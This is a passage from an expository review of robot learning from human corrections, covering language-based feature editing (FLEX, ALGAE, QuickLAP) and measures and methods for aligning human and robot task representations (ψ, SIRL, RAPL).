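They compared FLEX with ALGAE, which here also received the correction, and with two other methods. One starts with an exhaustive list of features and only removes features from it. The other asks for the whole new list in a single prompt. All four used GPT-4o. The scores again run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

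| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removing only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE and the removing method each did well in scenarios that needed the one kind of edit they could make, and usually much worse in others. The single prompt could in principle make any edit, but its results were erratic. The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's own operations, so the scores show that the operations work but don't measure how often real corrections need each one.

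Two of the kitchen scenarios start with the same features (distances from the goal, the stove and the fridge) and the same sentence. The correct response in one is just to remove the fridge feature, but in the other the robot must also broaden the stove feature to all heat sources. The sentence doesn't indicate which response is correct, so the model has to infer it from the scene and general knowledge.

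The researchers also ran each operation separately 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would contain at least one. FLEX's near-perfect scores suggest that many of them do not change the robot's path, at least on a small grid.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it was an old model by the time of these tests. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The single prompt might improve the most, since it gives the model the least guidance, and the advantage of three separate operations could then shrink.

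### Corrections that build on one another

In a household, a robot would receive many corrections over time. The researchers imitated this with a simulated seven-joint arm and three tasks: keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable objects, and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. Each task had five stages with different objects, and the robot kept its feature list from one stage to the next. The coffee task went as follows:

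1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the person tells the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so the robot's wish to be near the bowl conflicts with avoiding the laptop. The person tells it to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone lies by the laptop. The robot avoids both, even if it has only a laptop feature, and the person sees nothing wrong.
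5. The laptop is gone. A robot with only a laptop feature carries the coffee over the phone, and the person has to correct it.

FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and did well at every stage from then on. This suggests it had already broadened the laptop feature before it needed to avoid the phone on its own. The other three methods needed more corrections, and their performance declined as they accumulated irrelevant features without broadening the narrow ones.

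Twelve people from a university then typed their own corrections for these tasks. Five had little or no experience with robots. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the removing method, with a different task for each method. The researchers told them what to teach and showed them the ideal path beside the robot's current one.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.047). FLEX rated significantly higher than the removing method only for understanding (p = 0.031). Participants did not rate FLEX significantly easier to use than either method.

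Participants watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. Afterwards, the researchers combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, and the other methods got worse. People's ordinary wording was therefore good enough to select the features, but the weights depended entirely on the experts' demonstrations. As with FERL, no participant taught the robot from start to finish.

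### Asking what makes one example better

A person may find it easier to explain a choice than to describe a feature from scratch. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two examples they prefer, which one is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The researchers treat any feature a person does not mention as irrelevant to that choice.

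Naming the features behind a preference produces extra training data. Suppose someone says they prefer one of two mushrooms for its colour and smell, and the mushrooms also differ in texture, shape, height and weight. Swapping any of these four values between the mushrooms should not change the preference. There are 15 ways to swap one or more of them (2⁴ − 1), so one answer yields 15 more comparisons.

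In an online study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, this method learned more accurate rewards than plain comparisons did from the same number of examples, especially when few features mattered. Explaining the choice did not significantly increase time or difficulty, though a moderate increase could easily go undetected with only 12 people per group.

The method can only select from features the robot already has. It also assumes that people mention everything they care about, but the work on underspecified features showed that people often neglect things that matter to them. Peng and colleagues take the more cautious of two options. They swap only the values in the pair the person saw, without assuming that the feature never matters.

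### Words do not say how far is far enough

"Don't spill coffee on my laptop" does not say whether the cup should stay 20 centimetres away or 60. FLEX's prompt for the arm includes an example function for distance from a book, which has this form:

φ(s) = average over the matching objects of max(0, 0.4 − d)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and an object. The feature is zero beyond 40 centimetres and increases steadily as the hand gets closer to the object. If GPT-4o copies this form for the laptop, the 40 centimetres come from the researchers' example, not from the person.

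Averaging over objects can also have unintended effects. When the hand is 10 centimetres from a laptop, the feature is 0.3. If a phone lies a metre away on the same table, the average falls to 0.15, which halves the penalty for approaching the laptop unless the robot learns a new weight.

If the person then says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the part about how much. The FLEX researchers acknowledge this and suggest that later versions learn from both parts of such a sentence. QuickLAP already uses words to change weights. For each feature, a language model estimates whether the sentence concerns it, how much its weight should change, and how precisely the sentence specifies this. The robot then combines the words with the person's push:

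Δθ = (1 − κ) · Δθ_push + κ · Δθ_words

κ is close to 1 for a precise sentence and close to 0 for a vague one. Suppose the push alone would raise the laptop weight by 0.6, and the model translates the words into a rise of 1.0. The weight rises by 0.8 if κ = 0.5, but by only 0.64 if the person just says "Careful!" and κ = 0.1. The weights of features that the sentence isn't about hardly change, so an accidental lift distorts the height weight much less.

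Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with 15 non-experts in a driving simulator. Combining words and steering led to smaller errors than steering alone (p = 0.040) or words alone (p = 0.015). With simulated people, words alone had been almost as good as the combination, but they spoke in terms of the car's features. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", and one told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it.

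But changing the weight doesn't change the feature's shape. If the laptop feature is zero beyond 40 centimetres, no weight will make the robot stay 60 centimetres away, and someone has to raise the cutoff instead.

A language model may not be a good source of such amounts either. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied robots controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. After watching a video of a failure, a person wrote a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", and the system briefly added that movement to the robot's own. On tasks the robot had been trained on, these corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts. Corrections that GPT-5 mini wrote from the same videos rescued none in up to ten tries.

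The comparison used a small model with a simple prompt, and the researchers wrote the human corrections themselves. Even these corrections did not fully specify the amounts, because the researchers had decided beforehand how large a movement "more" could mean. A feature trace avoids this problem because it ends where the person thinks the distance is enough. A robot could take a feature's name from a sentence and its range from one or two traces, but neither ALGAE nor FLEX does this.

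### Generated code needs known objects

The code that FLEX writes looks up every object with the property "electronic". This works in the simulator because someone has listed each object's position and properties. A household robot would have to work these out itself, as it would for the relational model that Ngui and colleagues built. If the list includes that a violin is wooden but not that liquid damages it, FLEX cannot broaden a feature to protect the violin. Spot's cameras supplied part of this information, the names and positions of five kinds of object, but ALGAE did not need the objects' other properties.

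Some things people care about are not properties of objects. The FLEX researchers expect that language will not be enough for some tasks with fast movements or soft objects, where people may need to show what they mean. Vague wording is easier to deal with. In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues use a language model to infer what a person is referring to from an ambiguous instruction and the demonstrations.

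### The model's guess may not be this person's preference

GENERALIZE builds on GIFT, the method whose example was packing for an art class. In GIFT, GPT-4o infers a person's intent by comparing their demonstrations with paths they would not prefer, then uses that intent to match new objects to familiar ones. In simulations with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, matching by intent predicted a person's preference between two paths more accurately than matching by appearance or name. It beat the next best method by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones.

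Amin and colleagues warn that the inferred intents may be unpredictably broad or narrow. From a remark about a laptop, a model might conclude that the robot should protect laptops, electronics, or anything that liquid can damage. Only the last group includes a paper notebook. The researchers suggest having the robot ask further questions when it is unsure, but GIFT does not yet estimate its own uncertainty.

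The tests of FLEX used preferences that almost everyone shares, such as keeping a flame away from paper. But someone might want to protect a borrowed work laptop and not care about an old phone, and FLEX would probably make the robot avoid both. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations match what the person wants. The FLEX researchers say much the same about unusual preferences and propose building a model of each user.

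With FLEX, the person can object in another sentence, but only if they notice the mistake. The study's participants judged the robot by its path, and in the fourth stage of the coffee task, a robot with only a laptop feature would have looked as if it had learned to avoid phones too. Since FLEX's features have names, the robot could also tell the person, "I will keep coffee away from all electronics," so they could correct it before anything spills.

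## What does it mean for a robot and a person to represent a task alike?

A representation is the set of task aspects that a person or robot considers when planning or judging behaviour. A robot that avoids only laptops and one that avoids all electronics can take the same path even though their representations differ.

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) review more than 100 papers and argue that many failures of robot learning occur because the robot's representation does not match the person's. People push or demonstrate according to what matters to them, but the robot interprets their input as if they were attending to what is in its own representation. A robot can therefore respond to a push away from a laptop by lowering a penalty on height. The argument also covers robots that copy a person's actions without learning a reward. If someone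 slows down to carry a cup past a sleeping cat, a robot whose representation leaves out the cat may slow down in the wrong places.

Bobu and colleagues conclude that people should teach a robot the representation itself before teaching it any particular task. The representation is smaller than the task and many tasks can share it, so this should take less teaching overall. *SIRL* gives an example in which a person's preference reverses but the features stay the same. The person usually wants their mug kept away from the laptop, but when it holds only a shot of espresso, they want it close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays clear. A robot that already has a feature for closeness to the laptop only has to change the weight on that feature.

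### Four requirements and a measure

Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation:

1. It captures everything that matters to the person. A cleaning robot whose representation contains only the amount of dust collected may dump the dust and sweep it up again.
2. It leaves out everything else, since irrelevant aspects invite spurious correlations.
3. The person can teach it with little time and effort.
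4. People can understand it.

They combine the first three in a measure of alignment, ψ:

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

For each situation *s*, φ_R(s) is the list of numbers in the robot's representation and φ_H(s) is the list in the person's. (Strictly, the robot's list is computed from its sensor readings and the person's from what they see and hear.) The matrix F is used to estimate each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the robot's. The recovery error is the sum of the squared errors in these estimates over all situations, using the F that makes this sum smallest. The last term is a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's list. A higher ψ means better alignment.

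The restriction to weighted sums reflects the third requirement. If F could be any function, a camera image would have no recovery error whenever the person's features could be computed from it. But the robot would need a huge number of labelled examples to learn that function, and far fewer to learn a weighted sum.

The formula does not include the fourth requirement. Bobu and colleagues expect to meet it with little extra work, because a robot that can estimate the person's features can show the person examples labelled with its estimates.

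In an invented example, the person cares about two features, closeness to the laptop and cup tilt, and each is either 0 or 1. The sum covers the four possible combinations, and λ is 0.1.

| The robot's features | Recovery error | Size penalty | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and tilt | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt only | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Laptop, tilt and eight irrelevant features | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

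The robot with only a tilt feature has to estimate closeness to the laptop from tilt, and its best estimate is half the tilt value. This estimate is off by 1 when the cup is level and above the laptop, and by 0.5 whenever the cup is tilted, whether or not the laptop is below. The squared errors are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. The robot with ten features has no recovery error, because F can give the irrelevant features a weight of zero.

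The order of the last two robots depends on λ, which the designer chooses. With λ = 0.2, the robot with ten features scores −2.0 and the one without a laptop feature scores −1.7, so the robot that can never learn to avoid the laptop now ranks above the one that could learn to with enough varied feedback. A designer who is more worried about missing features than about extra ones should therefore keep λ small.

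A high ψ does not guarantee that people can understand the representation either. Suppose a robot's two numbers are tilt plus closeness and tilt minus closeness. F can recover both features exactly, so this robot also scores −0.2, but a person inspecting the two numbers would probably not recognise either.

### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues use the requirements to compare the representations robots commonly use for learning. One is an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network learns all at once. Unlike the features in a feature set, the individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. Another is a graph of points and links, as in the models that Ngui and colleagues tested.

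| Representation | Can it lack something that matters? | Size | Main human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Only if the sensors miss it | Very large | Many varied examples of the task |
| Feature set | Yes | One number per feature | Designing or teaching each feature |
| Embedding | Yes | Small, fixed by the designer | Choosing training tasks or answering questions |
| Graph | Yes | Links can grow with the square of the number of points | Specifying the points and links |

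No kind of representation meets all four requirements. A robot that learns from raw observations may need thousands of demonstrations of each task to behave well in a wide range of situations. Training it first on many related tasks reduces this number, but then the designer has to predict which tasks the person will want, which is much like predicting the features.

A network can learn an embedding without human labels by training on a substitute task, such as reconstructing an image or predicting what happens next. The designer hopes that doing the substitute task well requires the same information as the person's task. But to reconstruct an image of a table, the network may need to encode the pattern on the tablecloth, which the person may not care about. Graphs are easier to understand than embeddings, but they take a lot of work to build because any pair of objects might need a link.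 Ten objects form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

FERL, PCB and FLEX all expand feature sets. In terms of ψ, a new feature is worth adding if it lowers the recovery error by more than λ. For the robot with only a tilt feature, a laptop feature lowers the error by 1.5 and adds a penalty of 0.1. A second copy would add another 0.1 without lowering the error. A robot cannot calculate this because it does not know φ_H, so it has to rely on indirect signs such as a low β̂.

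### What the measurements show

Few studies have measured alignment in this sense, and Bobu and colleagues found none that included graphs. They cite a 2022 study by Tucker, Zhou and Shah in which an embedding trained partly on human task data was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

The evidence cited for feature sets comes from the FERL experiments. Learning with features taught by an expert produced about a third of the error of learning from the raw state, but the noisier features that people taught with a mouse gave no clear advantage.

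This is a new reading of FERL's results, not independent support for the theory. The original comparison measured errors in the learned rewards, which depend on the weights as well as the features. Bobu and colleagues replotted the data using ψ, with λ = 0.0001, and took the researchers' own formulas as the person's representation. The results show how well each method recovered features the researchers had chosen, but not whether a person would attend to those features.

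### Asking which movements are alike

In *SIRL*, people pick which two of three trajectories are most alike, without having to divide what they care about into separate features. Someone might pick two quite different-looking paths because both stay low and far from a laptop. The robot learns from the answer which differences to ignore.

The robot uses the answers to train an embedding φ of whole trajectories. Let d(ξ, ξ′) be the squared distance between the embeddings of two trajectories. If the person says that ξ₁ and ξ₂ are alike and ξ₃ is the odd one out, the loss is

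L = max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once both similar trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, are at least α farther from the odd one, ξ₃, than from each other. Suppose α is 2, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are 1 apart, and their distances from ξ₃ are 4 and 2, respectively. The first term is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, which counts as 0, and the second is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Training therefore moves ξ₂ and ξ₃ apart and brings ξ₁ and ξ₂ closer together.

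The robot then keeps the embedding fixed and learns each person's reward by asking which of two trajectories they prefer. Since similarity questions are not about what anyone wants, people with opposite preferences can contribute to the same embedding.

In simulation, the network reduced the raw description of an arm's trajectory from 2,037 numbers to an embedding of six. A simulated person answered according to four features: table height, cup orientation, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person. With 1,000 answers, the embedding predicted these features and new preferences better than any of the alternatives, which included an embedding trained to reconstruct trajectories and others trained on ordinary preference questions. With only 100 answers, it predicted preferences no better than a random network.

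The random network also often beat the networks trained on preference questions. The SIRL paper suggests that those networks had learned features that fitted the training data by accident, and that starting with a biased representation can be worse than starting from scratch.

In the user study, each of the ten participants also answered 100 preference questions for a scenario the researchers assigned, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the robot to stay high above the table. The shared embedding predicted these preferences better than a random network, with that person's similarity answers (F(1,18) = 6.02, p = 0.025) and without them (F(1,18) = 4.75, p = 0.043). Both improvements were much smaller than in simulation.

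The main reason to use similarity questions is to uncover features people cannot name. The study does not show that the questions can do this, because the researchers had already told participants that table height and the laptop mattered. They acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representations, and suggest a study with people who already have a robot and their own habits with it.

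Some participants also had trouble weighing the two features against each other. If path A matches path B in height and path C in distance from the laptop, the pair a person picks as most similar depends on which feature matters more to them, although the method treats the answer as independent of their priorities. This would presumably happen more often with ten features than with two.

### Ranking videos

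SIRL used the positions of the arm and objects. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to camera images with a method called RAPL. It defines two representations as aligned if, for any three videos, they agree on whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The robot therefore doesn't have to recover the person's features. Its representation can be a stretched or bent version of the person's, as long as the order of the distances stays the same.

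Nobody can compare every set of three videos, so RAPL works with a sample:

1. The person ranks three videos from best to worst.
2. The robot adjusts a pretrained vision network so that the best video is closer to the second best than to the worst. It trains only the last layer, which describes each image with 32 numbers.
3. To measure how far apart two videos are, the robot matches their frames in the way that gives the smallest total difference. Mathematicians call this optimal transport.
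4. The robot's reward is then higher the more closely its own frames match those of a video that the person likes.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, the robot trained with RAPL succeeded in about 70% of trials, roughly the same as when trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives exceeded about 10%, including the standard method of predicting the reward directly from the same rankings. With 100, 50 and 25 rankings, RAPL's success rate fell to about 65%, 58% and 45%. The robot used images only to compute the reward, and its controller received the objects' exact positions, so a robot that relied on images alone might do worse.

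*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with rankings from a real user and a physical robot arm. The robot had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but often did them in ways the user disliked. It put its gripper inside the cup, picked up a fork by the tines, or squeezed a bag of crisps in the middle. For each task, the user ranked videos 20 times. The learned reward then produced another 200 rankings automatically, which the robot used to adjust its behaviour. The table shows the share of 15 attempts that the user approved of.

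| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the robot learned from 100 human rankings without a learned reward. With 15 attempts, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two successes, so RAPL did about as well as learning from the 100 rankings on the cup and the bag, and perhaps worse on the fork. Its advantage over predicting the reward directly from 20 rankings is much clearer. Needing fewer rankings saves substantial time because, according to Tian and colleagues, collecting 200 for one task takes about a day.

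RAPL's rankings are about preferences, unlike SIRL's similarity questions. A representation learned from someone who wants the cup held by its handle may not help when they want something else, because the training didn't require it to keep other information. RAPL therefore moves away from the original aim of sharing one representation across many tasks, but it needs far fewer answers.

### Nobody can observe the person's representation

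To calculate ψ, the robot needs φ_H, which it cannot observe directly. It could ask people to label situations with feature values, but it would first have to know which features to ask about. Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical way to find the representation with the highest ψ. They offer the formula as a way to compare methods and find gaps in them.

Some of the strongest doubts come from *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of similar research in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Bobu and Peng co-wrote the review, which points out that the result of any comparison depends on the situations chosen. In ordinary photographs, for example, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture can look well aligned.

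The choice of situations matters for ψ too. Suppose the sum covers 100 situations and the cup is above the laptop in only two of them. Leaving out the laptop feature then adds at most 2 to the recovery error. An error of 0.14 in the tilt value in every situation adds about as much (100 × 0.14² ≈ 2), although the person might never notice the tilt error. Muttenthaler and colleagues note more generally that most measures are based on the assumption that small differences between representations are unimportant, even though a system may depend heavily on a signal that varies very little.

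The restriction to weighted sums can also be misleading. Suppose the person's sense of closeness is 1 directly above the laptop, 0.5 at 15 centimetres, and 0 from 30 centimetres onwards, and the robot knows the exact distance. The best straight-line fit to the person's values, taken every 15 centimetres from 0 to 60, gives 0.8 above the laptop, 0.3 at 30 centimetres and −0.2 at 60, instead of 1, 0 and 0. These differences count as misalignment under ψ, even though the robot has all the information it needs. Allowing more flexible functions would fix this, but would also make raw observations look better than they are in practice.

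A person's representation may also change while they teach. The review notes that the brain's response to the same thing varies with attention, context and repetition. A person who has just given ten traces about a laptop will probably pay more attention to laptops for a while. Bobu and colleagues want some of these changes. If the robot can see a useful tool that is hidden from the person, it should tell them, so that both have a better representation. But then φ_H is no longer a fixed target, and ψ could rise because the robot has adapted to the person or because the person has adapted to the robot.

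Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot shared by several people could learn the union of their representations, a separate representation for each person, or a union that it then narrows for each person. If two people both care about height and tilt, and each also cares about three things the other ignores, the union has eight features. Three of these are irrelevant to each person and could mislead the robot when it learns that person's reward. Separate representations avoid this, but both people have to teach the robot about height and tilt. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that choosing whom to align a system with can introduce bias, even when the designers don't realise they are making a choice.

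### Does a similar representation lead to better behaviour?

Muttenthaler and colleagues say that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour, because systems with different representations can behave identically, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps. Systems with similar representations can also behave differently if they use them differently.

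The reviewed evidence is mixed on whether models perform better when their representations are more like people's. Image-recognition models that perform better often agree less with human judgments. In one study of learning from few examples, models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them did better than those in between. However, adjusting vision models to match people's choices of the odd one out among images improved their ability to learn from few examples and to detect anomalies.

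The case for alignment is stronger for a robot with a missing feature than this general debate suggests. No weights on its existing features can make up for the gap, so the robot nearly always has to capture what matters to the person to behave well across situations. Even then, it can still behave badly if the weights are wrong. The case for removing irrelevant features is weaker, because they do harm only if the feedback fails to rule them out.

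### Do large pretrained robot models reduce the mismatch?

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models build on networks trained on huge collections of images and text, so they might already represent much of what people care about.

They still learn from accidental patterns. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the ideal as

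P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here *a* is the robot's action, and *u* is what should determine it, such as an object's shape and position. The variable *v* is something incidental, such as a background texture that always appeared with the object in training. If *u* stays the same, changing *v* should not change *a*. But a model may rely on *v* if it is easier to learn, even when *u* is more reliable.

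*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that some of the pretrained networks on which these models are built are much more susceptible to such shortcuts than others. The shortcuts consistently enter in the early layers, and some models are better than others at using the instruction to correct them in later layers. A training method that discourages shortcuts often eliminated them. Another method, from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), raised the average success rate on a test of visual robustness to 69.1%, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

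Other recent papers report aligned representations but mean something different by alignment. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) compares a model trained on about 1,000 hours of human video with one trained on about 1,000 hours of robot video. The two represented clips of three robots in nearly the same way, although the first was trained without robot video. *HARP-VLA* (2026) trains a model to match human and robot video more directly. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares a model trained to act in a simulated world with language models, and finds that its representations agree with theirs nearly as much as theirs agree with one another. These results may help robots learn skills from videos of people, but they do not show whether a robot carrying a cup past a laptop takes into account what its user cares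 about.

A large model could well contain a usable measure of closeness to the laptop among thousands of other numbers. As with the robot that had eight irrelevant features, but on a much larger scale, the person's feedback would have to single out the few numbers that matter. Simulations by Tian and colleagues suggest how much this feedback can help. A reward computed from a vision network pretrained on photographs had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the true reward, so it was no use as a guide. After 150 rankings, the same type of network reached 0.59.

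That network is small and old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may need less correction. As of October 2026, no study appears to have tested this by checking how easily a particular user's features can be recovered from a large pretrained robot model.
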